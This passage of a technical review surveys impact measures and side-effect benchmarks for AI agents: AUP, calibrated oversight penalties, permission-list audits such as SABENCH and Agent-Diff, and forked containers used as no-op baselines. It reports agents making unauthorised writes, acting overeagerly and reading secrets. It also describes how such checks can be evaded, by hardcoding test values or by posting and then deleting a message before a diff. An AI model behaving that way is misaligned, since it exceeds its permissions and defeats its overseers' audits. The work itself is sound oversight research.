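Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley introduced SafeLife in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019). It has billions of states, compared with dozens in the gridworlds. The game is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid comes alive, survives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive, so a small disturbance can spread a long way. Wainwright and Eckersley judged that relative reachability and AUP both needed more research before they could be applied to large, changing environments.

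Six months later, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) reported the first such application. The agents earned reward for building patterns of grey cells in marked places or for removing red cells. The levels also contained green cells, which did not affect the reward. The side-effect score, which the agents never received, measured how much the green cells at the end of an episode differed from the arrangement that would have arisen if the level had run on its own.

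Random rewards over every possible screen would have taken far too long to learn, so the agent had a single auxiliary reward. The agent first acted at random for 100,000 steps. A neural network learned to compress each of the resulting screens into one number, which served as the auxiliary reward although it had no intended meaning. The agent spent the next million steps learning Q-values for this reward. For the last 3.9 million steps, it learned the task with the AUP penalty, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. This version divides the penalty by the number of auxiliary rewards instead of by a scale.

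The comparison agent used the same learning algorithm, PPO, with no penalty.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of the PPO agent's | Reward compared with the PPO agent |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

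A third agent had a simpler penalty that counted how many cells differed from the start of the level, much like counting changed files in a state diff. Where nothing moved unless the agent disturbed it, this agent did as well as AUP on side effects or better, but earned less reward. Where new cells appeared at random, it wandered and usually earned no reward. A container with logs and a nightly job is more like this task, so the comparison is some evidence for AUP over a plain count of changes.

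The results also depended on settings in ways that nobody could explain well. Four or eight auxiliary rewards worked worse than one, although extra rewards had helped in the gridworlds. With λ well above 0.5, the agent stopped moving. Side effects tended to increase with the number of training levels, and the main results come from levels the agents had trained on. Turner and colleagues suspected that one meaningless reward was enough because destroying a pattern lowers the value of most goals. This is plausible on a board where every cell affects its neighbours. Files on a disk are less connected, and losing the ticket history affects only goals that use tickets, so one arbitrary reward could easily miss it.

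Training time is another obstacle. If each command takes one second, learning one auxiliary reward over a million steps takes more than eleven days in a single container.

### How errors in the values add up

The accuracy of a learned penalty depends on the accuracy of its Q-values. The 2019 convergence proof shows that if every learned Q-value is within δ of the true one, the penalty is within 2nδ of its true value, where n is the number of auxiliary rewards. The factor of 2 appears because each term in the penalty contains two Q-values.

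In the ticket example, the true values are (0.2, 0.9) for the deletion and (0.8, 0.9) for the no-op, so the true penalty is 0.6. If each learned value may be off by 0.2, the penalty may be off by 2 × 2 × 0.2 = 0.8, more than the penalty itself. The learned penalty for deleting the tickets can range from 0.2 to 1.4, while a harmless command, whose true penalty is 0, can receive up to 0.8. The agent could therefore assign a larger penalty to listing a directory than to destroying the ticket history. To keep the error within a tenth of the true penalty, every value would have to be accurate to 0.015.

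Errors are a particular problem for goals that an action doesn't affect. The true difference for these goals is zero, and the penalty uses the absolute value, so any error increases the penalty. Each such goal in the auxiliary set therefore raises the measured penalty for acting.

One also has to know δ to use the bound. As with reachability, repeated runs from a saved state measure only the policy that someone tried, while a Q-value depends on the best policy. If the goal is to build the program, the best policy may be a single known command, in which case the success rate is a fair estimate of the Q-value. If the goal is to find past faults among thousands of tickets, another policy might do much better, and nobody can say by how much.

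Relying on the best policy also means that a deletion can count as reversible. Turner and colleagues proved in 2020 that AUP penalises reversible actions only lightly. If the agent can always get from either of two states to the other within k steps, then the value of any reward between 0 and 1 per step differs between them by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.97 and k at 3, that is 2.9 out of a possible 33. A light penalty makes sense for moving a crate and putting it back. But in the container, as with relative reachability, one of the available policies retypes the deleted tickets word for word. The true Q-value of the deletion would then be close to 0.8, not the 0.2 in the example.

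Training would hardly ever find the retyping policy, so a learned Q-value would probably stay near 0.2. That estimate would be closer to what the designer wants but further from the definition, and the error bound includes as error any difference from the definition.

### Scores in place of Q-values

Language-model agents don't usually come with Q-functions for a set of auxiliary rewards. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the form of the AUP penalty and drop the Q-values. In their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, several "overseers" give each possible action a score. An overseer can be a smaller language model, a hand-written check or anything else that returns a number. The penalty is

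Δ(s, a) = Σ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

where qᵢ is the score from overseer i and a₀ is a cautious baseline action. The agent has its own utility U for each action and chooses the one with the highest U(s, a) − λₜ · Δ(s, a).

The method also sets λ automatically. After each action, the system observes a loss ℓₜ between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and updates the weight:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α)

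Here α is the average loss the designer will accept and η is the step size. If both are 0.1, a violation raises λ by 0.09 and a clean step lowers it by 0.01. Nine clean steps cancel one violation, so λ stays level when one step in ten is a violation.

Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss over the first t + 1 steps is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1) / (t + 1)

where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ̄ is a weight high enough that the agent chooses the baseline in every state. The proof is short. Adding up the updates shows that the average loss exceeds α by exactly (λₜ₊₁ − λ₀)/(η(t + 1)). Above λ̄ the agent takes the baseline action, which has no loss, so λ falls again. It can therefore never rise more than one step, η, above λ̄, and putting that maximum into the formula gives the bound.

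The proof holds for any sequence of states, including one chosen by an adversary. It assumes that the baseline never causes a loss, that every other action has a penalty above zero, that the system observes the loss correctly, and that the starting weight is no more than one step above λ̄. The bound can be loose early on. If λ̄ is 2, λ₀ is 0 and η is 0.1, the second term is 0.21 after 100 steps and 0.0021 after 10,000.

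Under the update rule, λ can fall below zero after a run of clean steps, and a negative weight turns the penalty into a bonus for differing from the cautious baseline. Keeping λ at or above zero removes the bonus and leaves the bound intact. Even then, the rule relaxes the penalty whenever losses are below the target α, which lets them rise towards α.

### Games without a no-op

Overman and Bayati tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text adventures in which the player repeatedly picks one of about five options. The benchmark sorts ethical violations into 13 categories, such as deception, stealing and physical harm. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, rated how useful each option was for winning. Five copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, served as overseers, one each for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust.

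These games have no option for doing nothing (a no-op), because the story moves on only when the player chooses. In 2020, Turner and colleagues named environments without a no-op as an unsolved case for AUP. Overman and Bayati count violations with separate calls to Sonnet 4.5 and use the option with the fewest as the baseline. The loss is the number of violations beyond that minimum, so a player who has only bad options incurs no loss for choosing the least bad one.

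They ran two games with ten random seeds and 100 steps per run.

| Method | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0.0% | 35.0 | 0.0% | 250.0 |
| Target α = 0.05 | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Target α = 0.10 | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target α = 0.15 | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

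The violation rates were close to the targets. In the first game, the loosest target cut violations by about two-fifths without reducing reward. In the second, every target reduced reward by at least a fifth.

The zeros in the first row follow from the set-up, because the baseline is defined as the option with the fewest detected violations. The loss is a count, so an option with three more violations than the baseline has a loss of 3, while the theorem assumes losses of at most 1. The results show that the controller worked well in these games, but the theorem as stated doesn't cover them.

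With a no-op baseline, the penalty roughly measures how much the agent interfered. It may not when the baseline is the option with the fewest violations, because that option may itself be drastic. Suppose a player can give away a castle, which harms nobody, or stay and tell a small lie. Giving away the castle is the baseline, so its penalty is zero, although it may remove most of the player's remaining options. Staying is penalised because its honesty score differs from the baseline's. AUP would probably penalise giving away the castle more than staying.

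### What the bound certifies

The bound holds whatever the scores measure. If each overseer scored an option by the number of letters in its text, and no other option was exactly as long as the baseline, every alternative would have a positive penalty. A large enough λ would then force the agent back to the baseline, and the same proof would work. The agent would give up useful options for no reason and λ might have to rise much higher, but the average loss would still approach the target. The theorem therefore guarantees a rate of observed losses, but nothing about attainable utility.

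Better scores do help in practice. Overman and Bayati show that if every harmful action has a penalty of at least κ, and no action beats the baseline by more than B in the agent's own utility, then λ never needs to exceed B/κ to rule out harm. They also show that if the overseers' errors add up to at most σ, the penalty shifts by at most 2σ. The arithmetic is the same as in the ticket example, but the consequence is milder because the controller can raise λ to make up for weak scores. Raising λ doesn't help if a harmful action gets exactly the same scores as the baseline.

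The bound then depends on observing the loss. In the games, a language model labelled violations. If such a model misses half of all violations and raises no false alarms, an observed rate of 10 per cent means a true rate of 20 per cent. In the container, somebody would first have to define a loss that registers the deletion of the tickets soon after it happens. Limiting the average loss is also unsuitable for some harms. With α at 0.05, the bound allows one loss in every twenty commands on average, and one is enough to destroy the only copy of the ticket history. Overman and Bayati say that the method suits rare catastrophes less well.

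They also tested it on a coding benchmark, where the rate of unwanted outcomes again stayed near the chosen targets. In a separate gridworld, they used real Q-values as the scores, so the penalty was the AUP penalty and only the control of λ was new. The density of animals that the agent could harm varied with the seasons. At nearly equal violation rates of about 23 per cent, the agent earned a reward of 70 with an adaptive λ and 62 with a fixed one. This supports adjusting λ during a run, whichever quantity the penalty measures.

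### Penalising changes in belief

AUP as defined in 2019 assumes that the agent knows the state. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, adapts it to agents that see only part of it. A corrigible agent is one that lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi gives the agent five separate utilities, in order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, having low impact, and doing the task. Low impact is a belief-based version of AUP:

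BeliefAUP = (1/k) · Σ |E_b[uᵢ] − E_b′[uᵢ]|, summed over i = 1 to k

Here b is the agent's belief before acting, which assigns a probability to every possible hidden state, and b′ is the belief the agent predicts it will have just after acting. Each uᵢ rates a state between 0 and 1, and E is the average rating under a belief. The formula contains no Q-values, so what the agent could achieve later counts only if the designer builds it into a rating, as Nayebi does with a rating for whether the off switch still works.

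The belief has to cover every hidden fact that affects a rating. Suppose one rating is 1 if a readable copy of the ticket history exists and 0 otherwise, and the agent is 90 per cent sure that there is a backup outside the container. Deleting the local copy lowers the expected rating from 1 to 0.9, a difference of 0.1. If the agent were only 50 per cent sure, the difference would be 0.5. An overconfident agent gets the small penalty even if there is no backup.

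Averaging can also hide a change completely. Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that a service is running or stopped, and it sends a command that switches the service to the other state. The probability that the service is running is 0.5 both before and after the command, so the penalty is zero even though the command has certainly changed the service's state.

To compute b′, the agent needs a simulator that returns the next hidden state for each state and action. Nayebi's inaction is a purely symbolic reference that leaves the world as it was. This avoids the search for a no-op and works in a one-round game where nothing else happens. In the container, however, it penalises the agent for changes that happen on their own as time passes. If one rating depends on the report, the agent incurs a penalty even if it only waits while the nightly job runs.

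For language models, Nayebi suggests measuring distances between a model's internal representations, which takes a single pass through the model. According to the paper, these distances work for chats of about 4,000 tokens, but agents that use tools for hours will need richer training data, and extending the penalty to code generation is still in progress. Such a distance could be a useful warning signal, but the proofs use the difference in expected ratings, so they would carry over only if someone showed that the two measures stay close.

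### Verdicts for the container

In the coding agent's container, the original AUP penalty is an **estimate** if each auxiliary goal is simple enough for someone to identify the best policy and bound the error in its value, as with building the program. For goals such as finding past faults in the tickets, the learned value measures what one trained policy can do, with no stated error, so the penalty is a substitute.

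Calibrated Collective Oversight is a **substitute** that measures disagreement between scores. Its guarantee applies to a loss that the designer must define and observe separately.

Belief-based AUP is **inapplicable** as written. A restored container could replace the simulator, but a language-model agent keeps no probability distribution over the machine's states, so b is undefined. Asking the model for probabilities, or measuring distances between its representations, would be a substitute.

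## Lists of authorised changes as a substitute for a baseline

Recent benchmarks for tool-using agents measure side effects without reachability or Q-values. Evaluators list the changes a task permits, record what changed during the run, and count the changes that aren't on the list. They check whether each change was permitted instead of measuring how far the agent changed the world.

The record can be a write log or a state diff. A write log lists the agent's own calls that changed something, such as sending a reply. A state diff contains every lasting change, whoever made it.

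### Collateral damage in SABENCH

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABENCH, a benchmark of 201 office tasks with email, calendar and ticket tools. It defines collateral damage as the writes the agent made minus the writes it had permission to make:

CD(τ) = set(W(τ)) \ (A_explicit ∪ A_implicit)

Here τ is the record of a run and W(τ) is the sequence of successful writes in it. The backslash removes from the first set everything that is also in the second. Each write consists of a tool, an action, a target (a message, event or ticket), the fields it changes, and a flag for whether it reaches anyone outside the workspace. A_explicit contains the writes that the task's designers permitted. A_implicit covers only marking a message as read when the agent also replies to it, forwards it or otherwise handles it.

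W contains only successful writes. This matters because a log of requests would also include writes that the software refused, which changed nothing. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) audits the requests that agents sent to business software. The software refused 31 per cent of the attempted writes from agents working through a terminal, and 2 per cent of those from agents with ready-made tools.

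SABENCH uses a fixed program, not a language model, to judge each run. The program extracts the writes from the run, applies them in order to a copy of the starting state, and tests whether the resulting state meets the task's goal conditions. It separately checks each write against the permitted set.

In one task, the user asks the agent to respond to a client's urgent complaint about an API timeout. The complaint is in the inbox, and the ticket store contains a linked, open ticket about the same problem. The designers permitted only one write, a reply to the complaint addressed to its sender, and the goal is that this reply exists. An agent that sends the reply and then comments on the ticket reaches the goal, because the reply exists after the replay. But the comment is in neither permitted set, so it counts as collateral damage, labelled "internal" because nobody outside the workspace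 can see it. Four of the eleven models tested added this comment.

SABENCH counts the comment even though many managers would welcome it, because the benchmark measures whether the agent kept to its permissions and does not estimate harm.

### How much of the damage comes from ambiguous requests

Eleven language models each attempted every task once, for a total of 2,211 runs. Agents made unauthorised writes in 15.2 per cent of all runs and in 12.8 per cent of the runs that reached the goal. The second figure depends heavily on how SABENCH scores ambiguous requests.

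In 45 of the tasks, the request fits more than one item. For example, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, and there are two such emails. The agent's instructions tell it to ask which one the user means in such cases. The permitted set is therefore empty, and any write counts as damage, even if the agent happens to choose the right email. The list of goal conditions is empty too, so every run on these tasks counts as a success.

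| Tasks | Runs | With unauthorised writes | Successful runs | Successful runs with unauthorised writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 495 | 192 (38.8%) | 495 | 192 (38.8%) |
| All others | 1,716 | 145 (8.4%) | 1,477 | 60 (4.1%) |
| Total | 2,211 | 337 (15.2%) | 1,972 | 252 (12.8%) |

About three-quarters of the successful runs with damage come from tasks that had no goal. The rate for the other tasks, 4.1 per cent (95 per cent interval 2.2 to 6.4), is a better estimate of how often a run that reaches its goal also makes an unauthorised change.

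The models differed more in damage rate than in success rate. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 reached the goal in 88.1 and 87.6 per cent of runs, but made unauthorised writes in 7.5 and 23.9 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest damage rate, 5.5 per cent. An agent that never writes anything would have a damage rate of zero, so the researchers also counted runs in which an agent answered a clear request with a question and did no work. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of these, 17.3 per cent, so its low damage rate may be partly due to reluctance to act.

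### Failing the task for any unexpected change

In *Agent-Diff*, Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) use state diffs instead of write logs. They built copies of the commercial services Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar, and gave agents 224 tasks that required writing code to use them. A program saves the database tables before and after each run and compares them. Each task has a list of assertions about the diff, such as "one new calendar with this name", and a list of fields to ignore, such as the time of the last update.

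They then apply what they call a closed-world invariant. Every change must match an assertion or involve only ignored fields, and any other change reduces the task's score to zero. On a task with four assertions, an agent that satisfies three and makes no unauthorised changes gets 3 out of 4, while an agent that satisfies all four but also renames an unrelated channel gets 0. Across nine models, agents without documentation passed 29 to 76 per cent of tasks. These figures can't be compared with SABENCH's damage rates, because an agent could also fail by leaving the task unfinished.

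A diff is harder to evade than a log because it shows a change whichever command made it. But it shows only the differences that remain at the end. If an agent posts a message and deletes it a minute later, the final tables may match the original ones even though several people have read the message. A write log would contain both actions.

The closed-world rule also gives a stray rename and a deleted customer database the same score. *What Can One Bad Tool Call Destroy?*, from a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, adds a measure of severity called the Blast Radius Score, which takes into account how sensitive the affected resource is, how serious the action is, how far its effects spread and how much recovery would cost. In a pilot test, two agents that each gave in to 20 per cent of attacks had scores that differed by a factor of 89. However, somebody has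 to rate the severity. Recovery cost also brings back part of the reachability problem, because it depends on whether anyone can restore what the agent destroyed.

### When the starting state is the right comparison

None of these methods runs or simulates a world in which the agent did nothing. Under one condition, they don't need to.

Let s₀ be the starting state and s∅ the state that would exist at the end of the run if the agent had done nothing. An impact measure with the inaction baseline compares the final state with s∅, whereas Pysklo and colleagues compare it with s₀. If the environment changes only when the agent acts, the no-op leaves the starting state as it was:

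T(s₀ | s₀, no-op) = 1

Repeating the no-op leaves the environment in s₀, however long the run lasts. The state without the agent, s∅, is therefore the same as the saved starting state, s₀, and the two comparisons give the same diff.

Pysklo and colleagues meet the condition by giving each run a fresh database that nobody else can write to. SABENCH's replay meets it by design, since it starts from s₀ and applies only the agent's writes.

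The nightly job in the coding agent's container violates the condition. If a run lasts from 1:50 to 2:10 and the job replaces the report at 2:00, the starting state contains yesterday's report, but the no-op state contains today's.

| What the agent does | Report at 2:10 | Differs from starting state | Differs from no-op state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Today's | Yes | No |
| Stops the scheduler before two | Yesterday's | No | Yes |

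Comparing with the starting state gives the wrong result in both cases. It attributes an unauthorised change to an agent that never typed a command. If the diff covers files and tickets but not running processes, it also shows no unauthorised change for an agent that stopped the job. Krakovna and colleagues found the same fault in the sushi gridworld.

An evaluator could add the report to the ignored fields, but then an agent could overwrite it directly without penalty. Removing the job from the sandbox would make the two states equal again, but would also remove something the agent might damage.

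A write log works better here because it distinguishes the job's write from the agent's. In Froger and colleagues' simulated smartphone, a checking program compares the agent's writes with a set that people annotated beforehand and ignores events the agent didn't cause. Its verdicts matched human labels on 98 per cent of 450 runs.

But a write log misses delayed effects, as the stepwise baseline does without rollouts. If the agent makes a permitted edit to a file that the job reads, and the job then writes a corrupted report, the log contains only the edit. To tell how much of the new report is due to the agent, an evaluator needs the report that the job would have written anyway. The evaluator can get this by running a second copy of the container in which the agent does nothing.

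### Effects outside the record

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, apply the idea of a permitted set to agents in containers. They call an action overeager if it is outside the permitted set and either changes the state or reads from a sensitive place, such as a folder of access keys. SABENCH ignores reads, which would be a serious gap for coding agents because a state diff doesn't show that an agent has read a password.

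Recording everything an agent does in a container takes several methods. Qu and colleagues wrap commands such as "rm" and "curl" so that each use is logged. The wrappers miss the agent's built-in tools for reading and editing files, which don't go through the shell, so the researchers also collect the agent's own event stream and take snapshots of the files before and after the run. These methods still miss some actions. For example, a Python script written by the agent could send data over the network without calling "curl", and the snapshot would show the script but not what it sent.

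The snapshot also has to cover files outside the repository. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 207 incidents and exploits in which agents damaged or leaked files. In 42 per cent of the reports, the harm extended beyond the project to system files, secrets or the user's other files. Published incidents are not a random sample of runs, but the figure is a good reason not to limit the diff to the repository.

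Other effects occur inside the environment but do not appear in the agent's log. In *World of Workflows*, Gupta, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents on ServiceNow, a business platform where more than 4,000 rules and 55 workflows can react to a write. In one example, an agent assigns two pieces of equipment to a user, who then has more than three items. Because of this, one workflow lowers the user's clearance, which triggers a second workflow that removes equipment requiring the higher clearance. The agent's log shows only the two successful assignments.

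A state diff would show these changes, but the evaluator would have to decide which of them to permit. One audit record from Gupta and colleagues lists 88 database changes in four tables after one update. Under a closed-world rule, the evaluator would have to predict all 88 or fail the agent for a requested update. Agent-Diff avoids the problem by leaving internal effects such as notifications and analytics out of its copies of the services.

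The agents did much better when they could see these hidden effects. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 saw only the tools' replies, it completed 32 per cent of the long tasks, but only 4 per cent without breaking a constraint. When it could also see the database changes, the figures rose to 58 and 30 per cent.

### Omissions and permitted harm

A run with no writes counts as having no collateral damage, even if the agent's inaction causes harm. If the coding agent is allowed to move the configuration file that the nightly job needs, and never puts it back, the log contains only a permitted write. The designers could make returning the file a goal condition, but only if they thought of it beforehand.

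An authorised change can also be harmful itself. If the user asks the agent to delete all resolved tickets, and nobody has noticed that they are the only copy, the deletion does not count as collateral damage because it was authorised. An impact measure is supposed to penalise this kind of loss whether or not someone asked for it.

### Whether permission is easier to audit than impact

*Task Success Is Not Enough* defends the narrow definition because people can check it. A write either targets a permitted item and field or it doesn't, and anyone who disputes a verdict can point to the entry in the permitted set they would change. A learned Q-value for an auxiliary goal has no such entry.

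Checking a write against the set is easy, but people may not agree on what belongs in the set. Three people from outside the project judged 106 writes without seeing the program's verdicts. For 78 of the writes, a majority said either yes or no. The majority agreed with the program on 72 of these and would have allowed the other six, which the program counted as damage. The remaining 28 writes, about a quarter of the total, had no clear majority, so whether they belonged in the set was open to dispute.

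The researchers also recalculated the damage rate under looser rules:

| Rule | Runs with damage |
|---|---|
| Original permissions | 15.2% |
| Also allow marking any email as read, and comments or status changes on permitted tickets | 15.2% |
| Also allow any further action on a permitted item | 13.3% |
| Count only changes visible outside the workspace | 7.6% |

The second rule exempted only 12 of 421 unauthorised writes, so trivial bookkeeping doesn't explain the results. Counting only outside effects halved the rate, but the models ranked similarly (rank correlation 0.83) and ambiguous tasks remained far worse than the rest, at 27.3 against 2.0 per cent. Comparisons between models therefore seem fairly robust, but the 15.2 per cent figure depends on the choice of rules.

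Telling the agent what it may do also changes the result. Qu and colleagues prepared 76 coding scenarios in two versions that differed only in whether the prompt stated the limits of the user's consent. With the model GLM-4.6 in the coding agent Claude Code, removing the statement raised the share of overeager runs from 0 to 17.1 per cent. In their main set of 500 scenarios, where other features varied too, the difference was only 2.6 percentage points. A test with the permissions in the prompt measures whether the agent follows a list. Leaving them out is closer to ordinary use, where the agent has to guess what the list would contain.

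### A permitted set for the coding agent

For the failing rounding test, the designers might permit changes to the billing program's source files and to the temporary files that the tests create. Correcting the rounding would then be authorised. Deleting the test, rewriting the test script, erasing tickets and emailing a customer would each count as unauthorised. This classification is more useful than any that relative reachability or AUP could produce in this container.

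The permitted set for a coding task would need more bookkeeping exceptions than the one for an office task, because test runs leave caches and logs behind and package managers write to folders shared by the whole machine. Every exception that allows a harmless change also creates a place where a harmful one won't be counted. Permissions for files don't restrict what the agent writes in them, so an agent could make the test pass by adding a special case for the test's own numbers in a file it is allowed to edit. *Task Success Is Not Enough* therefore lists both permissions for particular files and checks on the meaning of the result among the requirements for a version for coding agents.

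Outside a benchmark, people rarely write a list of authorised changes for each request. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) attaches the information to the tools instead. Each tool comes with a declaration of its effect (pure calculation, reading, writing or destruction) and of the resources it reads and writes. A program can then check general rules, such as that the user confirmed every destructive call. Sending an email counts as destructive because the sender can't take it back. This approach suits a tool that cancels one order. But the coding agent's main tool is a shell, which can do nearly anything the agent's account allows, so an accurate declaration would have to call every command potentially destructive.

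The coding agent's container is classified as **substitute** because the evaluator counts unauthorised changes instead of measuring distance from a baseline. In a closed database that only the agent can change, the diff from the starting state equals the diff from the no-op state, though the evaluator still decides which differences count. In the container, the nightly job makes the two diffs differ. A write log avoids blaming the agent for the job's changes only by leaving out changes the agent caused indirectly.

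## Copying the sandbox to run the world in which the agent does nothing

An evaluator can copy a running container, let the agent act in one copy, and leave the other alone. Changes made by a nightly job cancel out when the evaluator compares the copies, because the job runs in both. This method needs no written transition model, since the software itself determines what happens next. But the untouched copy has to behave as the original container would have without the agent's actions, and the comparison misses the agent's effects outside the container.

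### Copying files and memory

A running sandbox consists of files on a disk and programs in memory, and a copy needs both from the same moment. If the files go back to an earlier state but a program doesn't, the program may look for files that no longer exist.

Copying everything is slow, so recent systems use copy-on-write. The copies share all their data at first, and the system duplicates a piece of data only when one copy changes it. *DeltaBox* (Dong, He and colleagues, 2026) does this for files by freezing the current disk layer and placing an empty, writable layer on top. Later edits go into the new layer, and the system restores the earlier state by switching back to the old layers. For memory, it uses the "fork" operation of Unix-like systems, which duplicates the table that records where each page of memory is, but not the pages themselves. When a program writes to a shared page,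 the system copies that page first.

This saves a lot of work because agents change little at each step. In the runs that Dong and colleagues measured, an average step changed 12.2 per cent of a program's memory and about 0.005 per cent of the files. *TimeTravelContainer* reports that six separately restored copies of a chip-design program that uses 5 GB of memory took up 25.1 GB, while six forked copies took up 7.5 GB. After each copy had done some editing, the totals were 27.9 GB for the restored copies and 12.2 GB for the forked ones.

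### Speed and completeness

The three systems below serve different purposes. *Crab* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) is mainly meant to let agents resume after a crash. After each turn (one reply from the model and the resulting commands), it checks whether files or processes have changed and saves only those that have. DeltaBox supports tree search, in which an agent tries several actions from the same point, and reinforcement learning, in which many runs start from the same state. TimeTravelContainer is for agents that operate large interactive programs.

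| System | Workload | Operation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crab | Terminal and code-repair tasks | Save | Median 0.1 s, 99th percentile 1.0 s |
| DeltaBox | Tree search on code-repair tasks | Save | 10.83 ms |
| DeltaBox | Tree search on code-repair tasks | Restore | 1.86 ms |
| DeltaBox | Up to 64 copies of one state | Fork | 0.55–5.1 ms per copy |
| TimeTravelContainer | Chip design with about 119,000 cells | Fork | 1.03 s, against 86.5 s to save and reload |
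| TimeTravelContainer | Chip design with about 719,000 cells | Fork | 3.01 s, against 185.7 s to save and reload |

The rows show that forking is fast enough for a no-op comparison, given that the median turn in Wu and colleagues' terminal tasks took 3.34 seconds. The rows aren't a ranking of the systems, because the machines and workloads differ.

DeltaBox is fast partly because it copies less. Its branches share the operating system's kernel and all files outside the task's repository. If the ticket database is stored elsewhere on the machine and the agent deletes it in one branch, it disappears from the other branch too, and comparing the two branches shows no difference. Copying a whole virtual machine avoids this problem but takes longer. On the same searches, the commercial sandbox E2B, which copies whole machines, took 1.07 seconds to save and 0.42 seconds to restore.

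The copy also needs to include background processes. Wu and colleagues crashed each sandbox once, at a random point in a task the agent was known to be able to solve. When they restored the conversation and the files but not the processes, two agents completed 28 and 42 per cent of their Terminal-Bench tasks. With Crab, both agents completed every task. In the coding agent's container, a copy of the files alone would have no running scheduler, so the nightly job would never start. The untouched copy would still have yesterday's report, and today's report would wrongly appear to be the agent's doing.

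Saving the container with Docker's "commit" command can cause this error, because the command drops background jobs, according to DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University.

### Related uses of forks

None of the papers on the three systems uses forks to compute an impact measure, and no published impact measure for language-model agents seems to use them either, though some recent work comes close.

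*BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark of safety and refusals in tool-using agents, compares branches that share the same history and environment snapshot and differ only in the intervention at the branch point. One intervention is to block the action. This is nearly a no-op comparison, but the benchmark uses it to assess when agents should refuse or ask for permission.

In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a sandbox to verify predictions about what a proposed action will do. Running the action there shows the state that follows it, but that state would also include the nightly job's changes.

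The pricing scheme in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* has the right form. It charges an action a by the risk it adds:

toll(a) = ρ(loss after a, then π⁺) − ρ(loss after a⁰, then π⁺)

Here a⁰ is a safe default fixed in advance, π⁺ is a fixed policy for all later actions, and ρ turns a distribution of losses into one number. When the action is sending an email, the safe default is to save a draft. The paper names a sandbox simulator as one way to obtain the two distributions, but it is theoretical and leaves experiments to a companion paper.

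### The comparison step by step

Suppose the coding agent is about to run a command at 1:50, ten minutes before the nightly job. The evaluator can measure the command's effects as follows:

1. Wait until no command is running, then save the files and memory together.
2. Fork an action copy and a no-op copy, each with its own disk, ticket database and clock.
3. Run the agent's command in the action copy, and let the same amount of time pass in the no-op copy.
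4. Let both copies run to a chosen horizon, here 2:10.
5. List the differences between their final states, leaving out fields such as timestamps.

The evaluator can check the resulting list against a set of permitted changes, or use the no-op copy as the baseline state of an impact measure. The fork supplies only that state, so to compute a reachability penalty, the evaluator would still need to know which states the agent could reach from it.

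The table compares the result with a diff from the saved state. Both diffs cover running processes as well as files.

| Command at 1:50 | Changes since 1:50 | Differences between the copies at 2:10 |
|---|---|---|
| List a directory | New report | None |
| Stop the scheduler | No scheduler | No scheduler, yesterday's report |
| Corrupt a file that the job reads | Corrupted file, new report | Corrupted file, wrong lines in the report |

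The comparison correctly avoids attributing the new report to the agent that listed a directory, since the report is in both copies. It also handles the corrupted file, which the write log could not. Every night's report is new, so a diff from the saved state can't show that this one is wrong. The no-op copy contains the report that the job would have written without the agent's edit, so the evaluator can see which lines the edit changed.

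Copies can also differ for reasons unrelated to the agent, such as two background processes finishing in a different order. The evaluator can find such differences by running a second no-op copy and comparing it with the first, since the agent acts in neither. The evaluator shouldn't ignore every field that varies, though, because the agent might make the variation more frequent.

### How many copies a rare side effect needs

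One pair of copies shows only one possible outcome. If a command causes a side effect with probability p in each run, the probability of seeing it at least once in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For this to reach 95 per cent, n must be at least

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

rounded up to a whole number.

| Frequency of the side effect | Forks needed | Machine time at 20 minutes per run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 10 hours |
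| 1 in 100 | 299 | 100 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 42 days |

At 5.1 milliseconds each, 299 forks take about 1.5 seconds, a negligible part of the computing time. The copies then have to run until 2:10, although enough machines could run them all at once. The calculation assumes that chance events differ between copies, but a program that seeded its random-number generator before the fork may draw the same numbers in every copy.

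Seeing a side effect once doesn't show that the command caused it. Suppose a lock file remains in 1 per cent of no-op copies and 2 per cent of action copies. The evaluator needs about 2,300 copies of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

The number of runs also grows over a task. Terminal-Bench tasks took 117 turns on average in Wu and colleagues' traces, so 299 action copies per turn would mean about 35,000 runs per task. But 70 to 87 per cent of turns on that benchmark left no lasting change in files or processes, so they don't need a comparison. Skipping them would reduce the total to between 4,500 and 10,500 runs. Turns that use the mail tool would still need a comparison, because a message can leave the machine without changing anything that Crab tracks.

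### What a copy leaves out

A container depends on things that stay outside every copy:

| Outside the copy | Consequence for the comparison |
|---|---|
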